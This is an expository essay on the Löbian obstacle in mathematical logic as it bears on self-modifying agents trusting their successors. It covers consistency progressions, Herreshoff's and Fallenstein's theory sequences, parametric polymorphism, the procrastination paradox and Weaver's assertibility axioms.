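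Some consistency proofs are still possible with stronger methods. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past the infinite, to prove that PA is consistent. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, and much later an ordinal called ε0. Gentzen assigned each proof in PA an ordinal below ε0 and showed how to simplify the proof step by step, lowering the ordinal each time. A descending sequence of ordinals must be finite, so the simplification eventually stops, and a fully simplified proof can't end in a contradiction. The argument assumes that there is no infinite descent below ε0, which PA cannot prove. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, writes that nearly everyone regards the rest of the argument as finitary.

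Other results carry out Hilbert's programme for a smaller part of mathematics. WKL0 is a theory of numbers and sets of numbers with an axiom about infinite trees. Every Π2 sentence it proves is also provable in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Many philosophers identify PRA with finitary reasoning, so *A Reverse Mathematical Analysis of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Basis Theorem* (2024) describes this as a partial realization of the programme. An agent that trusts PRA could use WKL0 for all four kinds of goal in the table. But WKL0 has less induction than PA, so it is weaker than the theories T considered here.

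Craig Smoryński argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem was enough by itself to defeat Hilbert's program, because ideal mathematics proves some true real statements that finitary mathematics can't. Michael Detlefsen replied that ideal mathematics only has to avoid conflict with real mathematics. Detlefsen's requirement seems right for an agent. If finitary methods could prove the safety of every program that the ideal axioms prove safe, the axioms would save the agent some work but wouldn't lead it to any new safe actions.

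### Handing the conditional rule on

The conditional rule lets an agent use the Π1 argument when it reasons about a successor. For any Π1 statement A, T proves:

1. not-A → Prov(not-A), because a calculation that finds a counterexample can be turned into a proof.
2. Prov(A) and Prov(not-A) → not-Con(T), because the two proofs together give a contradiction.
3. Con(T) → (Prov(A) → A), from lines 1 and 2.

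Line 3 is a reflection principle for Π1 statements, conditional on T's consistency. In the doubling game, it lets a parent under the conditional rule approve a successor that follows the plain rule in T. The successor doubles down on q only if T proves that q is safe. Safety is a Π1 statement, so line 3 gives "if T is consistent, everything the successor accepts is safe". The successor never self-destructs on its own move, so T also proves "if T is consistent, the successor is safe", which is the kind of sentence the conditional rule requires.

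An exact copy of the parent acts on proofs in T + Con(T) instead. The same three lines work for that theory, but the condition in line 3 becomes "T + Con(T) is consistent". The parent has only Con(T) to work with. It would need a proof in T of

*Con(T) → Con(T + Con(T)).*

By the deduction theorem, T + Con(T) would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.

A cleverer proof would not help, at least if the agents can search through all proofs. Let q be a program that self-destructs immediately. If the copy is safe, it doesn't accept q, so T + Con(T) doesn't prove that q is safe. An inconsistent theory would prove every statement, so T + Con(T) must be consistent. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so any proof in T + Con(T) that the copy is safe would yield a proof in T + Con(T) of its own consistency. The obstacle that stopped the plain rule at T therefore also stops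 the conditional rule at T + Con(T).

With Σ1 goals, the parent can't even approve every successor that uses the plain rule. Such a successor might start any machine for which T proves an eventual payout, and one of these machines might search for a contradiction in T and pay when it finds one. To be sure that the successor will start this machine only if it eventually pays, the parent has to show that if T proves not-Con(T), then not-Con(T) is true. Given Con(T), this means showing that T doesn't prove not-Con(T), which is the same as showing that T + Con(T) is consistent. The parent can't prove that from Con(T), so the conditional rule helps with delegation only when the goal is to avoid something.

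The parent also cannot generally approve a successor with more axioms. As Arbital, an online encyclopedia, explains, a theory with extra axioms proves everything the old one does, so if the new theory is consistent, the old one is too. To prove the successor's axioms consistent, a parent under the plain rule would therefore have to prove its own consistent. The conditional rule allows the change if T proves that adding the new axioms creates no contradiction unless T already has one. Gödel proved this, for example, for adding the axiom of choice to the other usual axioms of set theory.

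A group of agents can't get around the problem by proving each other's theories consistent. Suppose T proves that another theory U is consistent, and U proves that T is consistent. T can confirm that U has such a proof. Since Con(T) is a Π1 statement and T proves U consistent, the Π1 argument lets T prove its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh give the general result that no circle of consistent theories, however large, can have each member prove the next one consistent.

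The LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle* proposed that an agent believe, outside its logic L, that L is sound. The agent could then accept proofs in L from any source, including its subordinates. A reply pointed out that this seems only to create a new system, L′, which includes the belief that L is sound but not the belief that L′ is sound. The agent can then trust agents that use L, but not agents that, like itself, use L′. The conditional rule has the same limitation, although it assumes only that T is consistent, which is weaker than assuming soundness.

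### Adding one consistency statement after another

If T + Con(T) can't prove its own consistency, a designer could add its consistency as another axiom and repeat the step. Turing studied such progressions of theories in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Let T(0) be T, and let T(n+1) be T(n) with the added axiom Con(T(n)). If T is Σ1-sound, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before, according to *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016). At any finite stage, a single sentence can replace all the added axioms. For example, T(2) is equivalent to T plus "T + Con(T) is consistent", because that sentence already implies Con(T).

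The progression can continue past the finite stages. T(ω) combines the axioms of all the theories T(n), and T(ω+1) adds the statement that T(ω) is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains that if the axioms of T are true, so are those of every theory in the progression. The process has to stop before the Church–Kleene ordinal. The language can no longer express the combined theory at that ordinal, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes.

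Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence A, there is a version of T(ω+1), starting from PA, that proves A. An agent can't use this to establish every true claim of safety, and Walsh explains why. A consistency statement depends on how one describes the axioms, and the same axioms have many descriptions. If A is true, one description of PA's axioms is "the axioms of PA, together with the sentence n ≠ n for every number n that is a counterexample to A", because there are no counterexamples. PA can prove that if there is a counterexample, the theory described is inconsistent. So PA together with "the theory described is consistent" proves A. But to know that the description fits PA, the agent already has to know that A is true.

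Turing's proof uses a trick of this kind at stage ω+1, where somebody has to choose a description of T(ω). Turing saw the problem and wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value". One could use it to prove Fermat's last theorem, but only by assuming Fermat's last theorem when choosing the description.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statements with a stronger reflection principle. Under this principle, if the previous theory proves that a number has some arithmetical property, then the number does have it. He showed that progressions of this kind can reach every true sentence of arithmetic, not just the Π1 ones. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, worked out how long such progressions need to be. For example, a progression of length ω+1 is enough for any true Π3 sentence, which has one more "for every" than a Π2 sentence.

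These results also depend on how the ordinals are described. Franzen (2003), in *Consistency of formal systems*, pointed out that Feferman and Clifford Spector found ways to run through all the ordinals up to the Church–Kleene ordinal that still miss some true Π1 sentences. An agent that doesn't already know which descriptions to choose can't use a progression to learn everything it wants to know.

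The important question for trust between agents is how long a chain of successors can be. T(n+1) proves that T(n) is consistent, so for Π1 goals an agent that follows the plain rule in T(n+1) can approve a successor that follows it in T(n). The index falls by one with each handover until it reaches 0, as it does on Fallenstein's ladder, which uses stronger reflection principles than safety requires. The conditional rule in T is equivalent to the plain rule in T(1), so it allows only one handover.

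An agent that starts in T(ω) can choose a successor in T(n) for any finite n, because T(ω) proves that each T(n) is consistent. It could choose T(1,000,000,000), which allows a billion more handovers, but whatever number it chooses is finite and falls with each handover. An agent in T(ω+1) can leave that choice to its successor, and a higher ordinal allows more such choices along the way. Each handover still moves to a smaller ordinal, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agents eventually reach T(0).

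The agents could avoid this end only by leaving the progression. There are infinite sequences of consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent, but Łełyk and Walsh note that constructing them generally takes self-reference or other ad hoc tricks.

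## Trust that depends on an unknown number

Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with Yudkowsky on the Löbian obstacle, found one of these tricks. Each theory in Herreshoff's sequence trusts the next on a condition that would fail only if a particular number coded a contradiction in set theory. Fallenstein's 2012 scheme instead puts an unknown number directly into the axioms. Both let an agent approve a successor, which can approve its own successor, and so on without end.

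### Why each theory can't simply trust the next

The obvious way to get an endless line of agents is to give every theory a reflection principle for the theory after it. Let W(n) be PA together with, for every sentence A, the axiom

*if W(n+1) proves A, then A.*

This definition is circular, because W(0) depends on W(1), which depends on W(2), and so on. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, calls such a family a "waterfall" and reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a description of this kind, so the theories exist. But a short argument shows that they are all inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

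1. Each W(n) proves Con(W(n+1)), which is its reflection axiom for the sentence 0 = 1. It therefore proves E.
2. PA can prove line 1 for all n at once, because every theory in the sequence follows the same recipe.
3. Now reason in PA + E. By E, some W(n) is consistent. By line 2, that W(n) proves E, and it contains PA, so a contradiction in PA + E would also be a contradiction in W(n). Hence PA + E is consistent.
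4. PA + E has just proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
5. W(0) contains PA and proves E, so W(0) is inconsistent too. The same goes for every other W(n).

The result is the same as for the self-asserting theory S, even though no theory here refers to itself, at least not directly. Łełyk and Walsh credit a general version to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. No program can list an endless sequence of consistent theories extending PA if PA proves, for all n at once, that the nth theory proves the next one consistent. This does not rule out Herreshoff's sequence, because PA does not prove that condition for all n at once.

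### Herreshoff's condition

Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the usual set theory without the axiom of choice. Herreshoff's theory H(n) is PA together with, for every sentence A, the axiom

*if ψ(n), then if H(n+1) proves A, then A.*

For any particular n, PA can settle the condition by a mechanical check. For example, it can check whether the number 4,012 codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance. So H(0) has full trust in H(1), H(1) has full trust in H(2), and an agent at any point in the line can approve its successor for any goal.

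But PA can't prove "ψ(n) holds for every n". That sentence is Con(ZF), and if PA proved it, so would the stronger theory ZF. Line 2 of the argument above therefore fails. Each theory trusts the next, but PA can't prove that every theory in the sequence does.

That blocks only one route to a contradiction. To show that there is no other, suppose ZF were inconsistent and the first contradiction had the code 3. Then ψ(3) would be false. The extra axioms of H(3) would add nothing, since the "if" part of each would be false, so H(3) would be equivalent to PA. H(2) would be PA with a reflection principle for PA, which is PA(1) on Fallenstein's ladder. H(1) would be PA(2), and H(0) would be PA(3). ZF proves that every theory on the ladder is consistent, and the same reasoning works for any other code. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, H(0) is consistent", or equivalently, "if H(0) is inconsistent,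 ZF is consistent".

Suppose H(0) were inconsistent. ZF could then prove this, and from it prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H(0) is too. The remaining theories in the sequence are then consistent by the Π1 argument, since each theory proves the next one consistent.

Albert Visser had published essentially the same construction in 1988. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, the nth theory contains every instance of reflection for the next theory, unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. In that case, the nth theory is just a weak base theory.

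### The price

H(0) proves that ZF is inconsistent. We can show this by adding Con(ZF) to every theory in the sequence. H(n) + Con(ZF) then proves that H(n+1) + Con(ZF) is consistent. If it were inconsistent, H(n+1) would prove not-Con(ZF), which would then be true by reflection, contradicting the assumption. Con(ZF) also implies every ψ(n), which repairs line 2. The five-line argument now works again, with E as the sentence "ZF is consistent, and so is at least one H(n) + Con(ZF)". H(0) + Con(ZF) is therefore inconsistent, so H(0) proves not-Con(ZF), as does every other H(n).

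An agent that reasons in H(0) is therefore committed to believing that some number m codes a contradiction in ZF, that its descendant with that number reasons in plain PA, and that the chain of trust ends there. If ZF is consistent, this belief is false, but no agent in the chain will ever discover that, because each can check that its own number isn't m and conclude only that m is larger.

This is tolerable for a goal such as "never do harm", where consistency is enough, but not for "eventually succeed". If the agent is offered a prize machine that searches ZF for a contradiction, it proves the false theorem that the machine will find one, starts the machine and waits forever. The earlier prize machine example needed an axiom that no designer would choose, but here the false theorem comes from the scheme meant to make the agent trust its successors.

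### Fallenstein's sound sequence

In 2013 Paul Christiano and Fallenstein weakened the trust to get rid of the false theorem. In Fallenstein's workshop note, the theory F(n) is PA plus a single axiom:

*if ψ(n), then F(n+1) is consistent.*

Here ψ(n) refers to ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, but the consistency proof is otherwise the same as the one above. This time F(n) is also sound, because F(n+1) is consistent and so the one axiom that F(n) adds to PA is true.

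The agents give up trust in anything beyond Π1 statements. F(n) proves that F(n+1) is consistent, so by the Π1 argument it can conclude that whatever F(n+1) proves about harm never happening is true. But if F(n+1) proves that something will happen, F(n) can't conclude that it will. The false theorem needed that kind of inference, from "H(n+1) proves that ZF has a contradiction" to "ZF has one".

The note ends with a variant that doesn't mention set theory. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a contradiction in F(0) itself. If F(0) had a contradiction, and n coded the first one, F(0) would be equivalent to PA plus n successive consistency statements, which is the theory T(n) in Turing's progression starting from PA. Anyone who accepts that all the theories T(n) are consistent must accept that the F(n) are consistent too.

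The agents can go on forever even though each reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. F(n) proves everything that F(n+1) proves, and also Con(F(n+1)), which F(n+1) does not prove. But the loss of strength is very small. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by an ordinal, as Gentzen did for PA with ε0. The ordinals of the F(n) can't rise along the sequence, and ordinals can't fall forever, so at some point they must stop changing. From there on, all the agents are equally strong by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that every F(n) has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

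### Which endless sequences exist

Herreshoff's theories have full trust but prove a false theorem. Fallenstein's avoid false theorems, though their trust is limited. Logicians have worked out how far one can improve on either.

Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next consistent. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that it can, even if the theories are all sound, as long as PA doesn't prove that each theory in the sequence proves the next consistent. For goals of the form "eventually succeed", agents need Σ1-soundness, a stronger property than consistency. Walsh states that there is a computable sequence of Σ1-sound theories in which each proves the next Σ1-sound.

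One more step and the sequences stop. Σ2 statements are claims such as "from some moment on, the system makes no more errors", and a theory is Σ2-sound if all the Σ2 statements it proves are true. No program can list an endless sequence of Σ2-sound theories in which each proves the next Σ2-sound. The proof has the same shape as the five-line argument:

1. Suppose there is such a sequence. "Every theory after the first proves the next one Σ2-sound" is then a true Π2 statement, because for every theory a search finds the proof.
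2. The first theory is Σ2-sound, so it can't refute a true Π2 statement, and it is consistent with this one.
3. The first theory also proves that the second is Σ2-sound. Together with line 1, this says that the second theory starts an endless sequence of the same kind.
4. So the assumption that such a sequence exists implies that this assumption is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the assumption is refutable.

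The argument can fail at line 2 for a theory that is only consistent, because such a theory may refute true statements. H(0) refutes one when it proves that the condition ψ fails somewhere. Full reflection includes Σ2-soundness, so if a program can list the theories and each has full reflection for the next, at least one of them proves something false. Therefore no choice of ψ could have made all of Herreshoff's theories sound.

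Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved a stronger result for theories about both numbers and sets of numbers. They studied extensions of ACA0, a theory in which every arithmetical property defines a set, and Π¹₁ statements, which have the form "every set of numbers has property P", where P is arithmetical. Among extensions whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true, there is no infinite sequence in which each theory proves that the next one's Π¹₁ theorems are all true. This holds even for sequences that no program can list. Each of these theories has an ordinal rank, and the rank falls from each theory to the next, as on the ladders of the previous sections.

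| What each theory proves about the next | Can a program list an endless sequence? |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes, with sound theories |
| Σ1-soundness | Yes, with Σ1-sound theories |
| Σ2-soundness | Not with Σ2-sound theories |
| Every instance of reflection | Yes, with theories that are consistent but unsound |
| Π¹₁-soundness | Not with Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA0 |

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether the table's third row changes if the sequence may be more complicated than a program can list. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence. If the description specifies which sentences are axioms of the nth theory, a Π1 description is enough for an endless Σ2-sound sequence. If it must specify a code for the nth theory as a whole, and each theory refers to the next through that description, no Σ2 description works, though a Π2 one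 does. This is of little use to agents that write their successors' code, because a program can list any chain of programs in which each computes the next, so the table still applies.

### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's other scheme keeps one theory for all the agents. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, the post that introduced the doubling game, Fallenstein added a symbol K to the language of PA to stand for an unspecified whole number, and let the agent trust PA(K), the Kth theory on the ladder. The post now opens with a notice that its proof has a problem and that a second attempt has replaced it. The idea, which Fallenstein called "the parametric polymorphism trick", is easiest to follow in a version with a single theory, PAκ. Programmers call code polymorphic if it works unchanged for many types of data. Similarly, a proof in PAκ holds whatever number κ stands for.

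PAκ has the axioms of PA, with induction also for properties that mention κ, and one further axiom for every sentence A(κ):

*if κ > 0 and PAκ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).*

A(κ − 1) is the same sentence with κ − 1 in place of κ. If the theory proves that something holds for κ steps, an agent may conclude only that it holds for κ − 1 steps.

Löb's theorem doesn't strike here, because the trust never gets back to A(κ) itself. A proof by induction shows that the axioms are true no matter which number κ is:

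1. Let κ be 0. The new axioms all begin with the false condition κ > 0, so they are true. Everything PAκ proves is therefore true when κ is 0.
2. Suppose everything PAκ proves is true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. The new axiom says that if PAκ proves A(κ), then A(n) is true, and this is just what we supposed. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so is everything that follows from them.

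The argument takes place outside PAκ, since it uses the notion of truth for all arithmetical sentences, which PA can't define.

In the doubling game, call a program safe for n steps if no chain of at most n moves, starting with its own, ends in self-destruction. Every program is safe for 0 steps, and a program is safe for 1 step if it never self-destructs on its own move. The agent doubles down on a program q when PAκ proves "q is safe for κ steps". Suppose Quirrell offers it an exact copy of itself, and let κ be 3. The agent can reason as follows:

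1. The copy doubles down on q only if PAκ proves that q is safe for κ steps. This is plain from the code.
2. By the new axiom, any q that the copy accepts is safe for 2 steps.
3. The copy doesn't self-destruct on its own move, which is 1 step. Whatever comes after is safe for 2 more.
4. So the copy is safe for 3 steps.

The same proof works in PAκ with κ in place of 3. It shows that if κ > 0, the copy is safe for κ steps, and if κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent finds this proof and doubles down. Its copy, with the same axioms and the same κ, can do the same in the next round, and so can the copy after that. On the ladder, AI(7) had to hand over to AI(6). Here the parent subtracts only within its reasoning, and its successor starts again from κ.

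The agents also behave well in fact. When an agent accepts q, PAκ has proved "q is safe for κ steps", and by the induction this statement is true for every value of κ. So q is safe for any number of steps.

### What would an agent have to believe about κ?

An outsider can say all this, but the agent can prove only that its copy is safe for κ steps, not that it is safe without a limit. Normally a proof about an unspecified number can be turned into a proof about all numbers, but this requires that the axioms assume nothing about that number, and the axioms of PAκ mention κ. If PAκ proved that the copy is safe with no limit on its search, it would also prove that PA is consistent. Replacing κ with 0 throughout that proof would make all the new axioms trivial and give a proof in PA of PA's own consistency.

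The same substitution shows that PAκ proves nothing new about ordinary arithmetic. Fallenstein noticed a similar weakness in the original version, which proves only what PA(1) proves, and suggested adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so they create no contradiction, and the enlarged theory proves whatever any PA(n) proves. But no whole number is larger than all the others, so no value of K satisfies all the axioms.

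This makes it hard to say what a rational agent using κ would believe. If it thinks κ is a definite number, such as 3, it should expect its grounds for trust to run out after three steps, and its successor should have only two left. If it thinks κ could be any number, it should conclude that its copy is safe without limit, but the axioms don't allow that conclusion. The agents continue forever, yet they reason as if their assurance might end at some step.

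κ does describe one situation, a game that ends after an unknown number of rounds, where κ is the number of rounds left. The successor will have one round fewer, which is why the parent must subtract one from whatever the successor proves. The successor will know no more about the number than its parent did, and an agent has no reason to care about safety after the game ends. This reasoning would be sensible for a player with a finite but unknown future. But a designer wouldn't want it in a machine that is supposed to stay safe indefinitely, because the machine would act without establishing what its successors do after step κ, a period its goal doesn't cover.

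Fallenstein raised this kind of worry from the start, writing that the real question was whether the construction is "just a hack" or points to a solution. The proof seemed too closely tied to the rounds of Quirrell's game to be elegant, and Fallenstein was not at all sure that the idea would still work for agents that maximise expected utility.

### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives an example, taken from an earlier note by Yudkowsky, which suggests that something like the subtraction of one is needed. An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button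 or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that it is fine to do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every step, so the button is never pressed.

The only harmful step in this reasoning is the one from "my later self will have a proof that the button gets pressed" to "the button gets pressed". An agent whose theory contained a reflection principle for itself could take that step, but its theory would be inconsistent. Herreshoff's sequence shows that the paradox doesn't depend on inconsistency. Suppose agent n reasons in H(n) and waits if it finds a proof that the button will get pressed later. H(n) can prove that agent n+1 either presses the button or has such a proof in H(n+1). Since H(n) trusts H(n+1), it proves that the button will get pressed, so every agent waits. Each relies on the false story about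 ZF, in which some distant successor is left with plain PA, can't justify waiting any longer and presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent reasoning in ordinary set theory avoids the paradox. It cannot justify waiting because of the Löbian obstacle, so it presses the button at once. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also report almost the same problem in a system by Christiano and colleagues, which replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle. So the paradox is probably not an artefact of formal proofs.

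A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* diagnoses the paradox as recursion without a base case, since the reasoning leads from each agent to the next and nothing ends the chain. An agent does press the button if the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in some order among its successors that can't descend forever. A countdown would be enough. An agent that must press the button by step 100, and whose successors inherit the same deadline, can wait for 99 steps without harm. This diagnosis seems right, and it shows that the paradox rules out an agent that combines unlimited trust in its successors, an unlimited future and a goal without a deadline.

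Agents that have to stop searching for proofs at some point can't rely on the second row of the table to avoid the paradox. There are endless sequences of Σ1-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ1-sound, and "the button gets pressed" is a Σ1 statement. Suppose a line of agents used such a sequence, each with a limit on how long it searches for proofs, and suppose a program could calculate limits that were always long enough. Then every agent would find its proof and wait, so the button would never be pressed, but the theories would prove that it gets pressed. Σ1-sound theories can't prove a false Σ1 statement. So no program can calculate sufficient limits, and sooner or later some agent's search fails and it presses the button.

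PAκ avoids the paradox because it can't rule out that κ is 0. Suppose the goal is "the button gets pressed within κ steps from now", and the agent considers waiting. At the next step, its successor will either press the button or have proved that the button gets pressed within κ steps from then. In the second case, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the button gets pressed within κ − 1 steps from then, which is κ steps from now, so waiting would meet the goal. But the axiom applies only if κ > 0, and if κ is 0, the goal requires pressing the button now. The agent therefore finds no proof in favour of waiting, and it presses. The same gap blocks the proof when the goal is open-ended, such as "the button gets pressed some day". An agent with PAκ can therefore hand over a goal that counts steps, but it has to carry out an open-ended one itself.

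Another way to bound a goal in time is to give later results less weight. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a safe default action. The agent accepts an alternative suggested by an untrusted part of itself if a proof shows that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to trust the successor's proofs of such comparisons. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the rewards have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. After ten steps, later rewards can add at most 1/1,024. "Action a is at least as good as action b" can then be false only if, at some finite point, the total reward from b exceeds the total from a plus the most that a could still add. If the rewards are computable, a finite calculation would reveal this, so the comparison is a Π1 statement and the agents can use Fallenstein's sound sequence indefinitely.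 They also won't procrastinate, because pressing a button now yields more than pressing it later, and a sound theory doesn't prove that waiting is just as good.

### Nested universes

In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar built a working version of the idea in HOL4, a program for checking proofs, and described it in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. HOL is higher-order logic, which can be used to reason about functions and sets as well as numbers. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace itself with an updated version. The system could require a proof that the new version behaves well until the next replacement, and check that its replacement mechanism is unchanged. If updates may change the mechanism too, the system has to require a proof that the new version is safe, including whatever it may later install, and whoever verifies the system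 has to infer "it is safe" from "there is a proof that it is safe".

Fallenstein and Kumar describe HOL inside HOL, prove that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model of it, and construct one model in which the inner sentences mean the same as the outer ones. If the inner copy proves A, then A is true in that model, and so A holds outside. By Gödel's theorem, this argument needs an assumption that HOL can't prove. They assume a universe of sets that is large enough to contain copies of the objects HOL's sentences are about and whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. That is an uncountable size that can't be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining fewer than that many smaller sets.

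Used once, the assumption gives trust in proofs that don't rely on it. Trust in proofs that assume one inaccessible takes two, one inside the other, and in general n + 1 nested inaccessibles justify trust in proofs that assume n. That is a ladder again. To get off it, the two researchers let the number of nested universes vary together with the number of updates. The system installs a version v if HOL proves:

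*for every t, if there are t nested inaccessibles, then v is safe for t updates.*

Suppose there are three inaccessible cardinals. The system has proved this sentence for v, and it can use one of the cardinals to build a model that still contains two. In that model the sentence applies with t = 2, so v is safe for 2 updates. If the original system also behaves well until it installs v, it is safe for 3 updates. The same reasoning works for every t, so HOL proves the required sentence about the original system, and any later version may use the same proof. Fallenstein and Kumar call the technique model polymorphism because their proof uses a slightly different model for each t.

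This is a conditional rule, with nested universes in place of Con(T). The version with Con(T) allowed only one handover. Here each handover uses up one universe but also leaves one fewer update to come, so the two reductions cancel out. The variable t plays the role of κ, but it is an ordinary variable in a sentence about all numbers, and it is clear what someone who accepts that sentence believes.

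To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, someone has to accept that for every t there are t nested inaccessibles. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows if ZFC has a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible with as many inaccessibles below it as its size allows. They call this a much stronger assumption, though not an uncommon one in set theory. If HOL could refute the existence of five nested inaccessibles, the required sentence would be trivially true for every t from 5 upwards. The system would then install any update that it could prove safe for 4 updates, whatever happened afterwards.

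Existing systems mostly require less. Fallenstein and Kumar mention Milawa, a theorem prover that lets a user replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one could already prove. The old checker doesn't have to be correct, because the new one can't add errors. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could relax the requirement to a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would let the system grow stronger as it changed. In Amin's stack of interpreters, each gate's rules can also be changed, but only through the gate one level up. Amin lists the general theory of such repeated steps of trust as an open question.

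## Acting on warrant instead of truth

The remedies in the last section give an agent new axioms so that it can prove more about its successors. The mathematician Nik Weaver instead proposed changing what the agent counts as a good enough reason to act. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, an agent may act once it has proved that the claim "this action works" is *assertible*, meaning that the claim has a perfect rational justification. An agent can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, although Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that they are all true. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), Weaver gave a tutorial on his paper at the December workshop that also produced Fallenstein's sound sequence.

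### Four cases in which the agent is stuck

Weaver starts from four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which an agent ought to be able to act but can't. Suppose an agent that reasons in T may launch a spaceship only if it proves A, the sentence "the ship won't explode".

In the first case, the agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent has checked the assistant's code, so it can prove Prov(A). But it has no reflection principle, so it can't infer A from Prov(A). It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows every line will pass.

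In the second case, which needs no assistant, the agent proves by a short argument that T has a proof of A. It may have a procedure for writing that proof out, but the proof is astronomically long. The agent knows how the calculation would end, but it can't act until it finishes the calculation.

In the third case, A has the form "for every n, B(n)", for example "for every n, the ship survives its nth flight". The agent proves that T can prove each of B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, but it can't conclude that B(n) holds for every n. Every consistent T has this gap. Let B(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves B(n) for each n, because either a calculation confirms that n is not such a code, or n is such a code and T is inconsistent and proves everything. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "for every n, Prov(B(n))". If T also proved "for every n, B(n)", it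 would have proved Con(T).

In the fourth case, the agent proves "A or Prov(A)" without proving either half. Weaver's example, from Muehlhauser's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. Suppose the ship is safe if the hypothesis is true, and provably safe if it is false. Launching seems justified either way, but the agent doesn't know which half holds. The machine that explodes if it finds a contradiction in T is another example. It is harmless if T is consistent, and if T is inconsistent, T proves everything, including that the machine is harmless. So T proves "the machine is harmless, or provably harmless".

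### Why "provable" is not enough

The designer can handle the first two cases by letting Prov(A), Prov(Prov(A)) and so on license every action that A licenses. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent launches the ship without inferring A. But "for every n, Prov(B(n))" and "A or Prov(A)" don't have the form Prov(…), so the agent still can't act in the third and fourth cases.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein 2013) describes a further objection from Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. Suppose the assistant displays a statement whenever it has a proof of it, a proof that such a proof exists, or any longer chain of this kind. When A appears, the agent knows that there is a chain for A but not how long it is, and none of its licences covers that case. If the display also showed the chain's length, the agent could act.

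Fallenstein then defends the agent's reluctance with a parable. A young mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis advisor has established it, the advisor believes it because of an earlier advisor, and so on through an endless past. Everyone has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. This can't happen if the theorem is passed on with a number and each person has to add one to the number received. If a theorem arrives with the number 1,585, someone at most 1,585 advisors back has proved it.

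Trying to cover all the levels with one self-referential licence is dangerous. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N that T proves equivalent to "A, or N is provable". T therefore proves "if Prov(N), then N", so by Löb's theorem it proves N. This works for every A, including "self-destructing is safe", so an agent that accepted N as a licence would do anything.

Weaver also rejects simply deleting "it is provable that" wherever it occurs. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's theorem. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

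### Axioms for "assertible"

Write □A for "A is assertible". The justification can be any argument that compels rational agreement, whether or not it is a proof in T. Weaver gives □ six axioms:

- □(A and B) ↔ □A and □B.
- □(A or B) ↔ □A or □B. A justification of "A or B" has to justify one of the two.
- □(for every n, B(n)) ↔ for every n, □B(n).
- If □B(n) for some n, then □(for some n, B(n)).
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
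- A → □A. Weaver calls this *capture*.

The third axiom says that if each instance of a general statement is assertible, then so is the general statement. Formal provability lacks this property because formal proofs are finite. Weaver (2011) explains in *The semantic conception of proof* that the proofs of the instances can be combined if justifications may be infinitely long. So a sentence may be assertible on grounds that no machine could check in full. Capture holds because a proof must be recognisable as one, so any proof of A also shows that A is provable.

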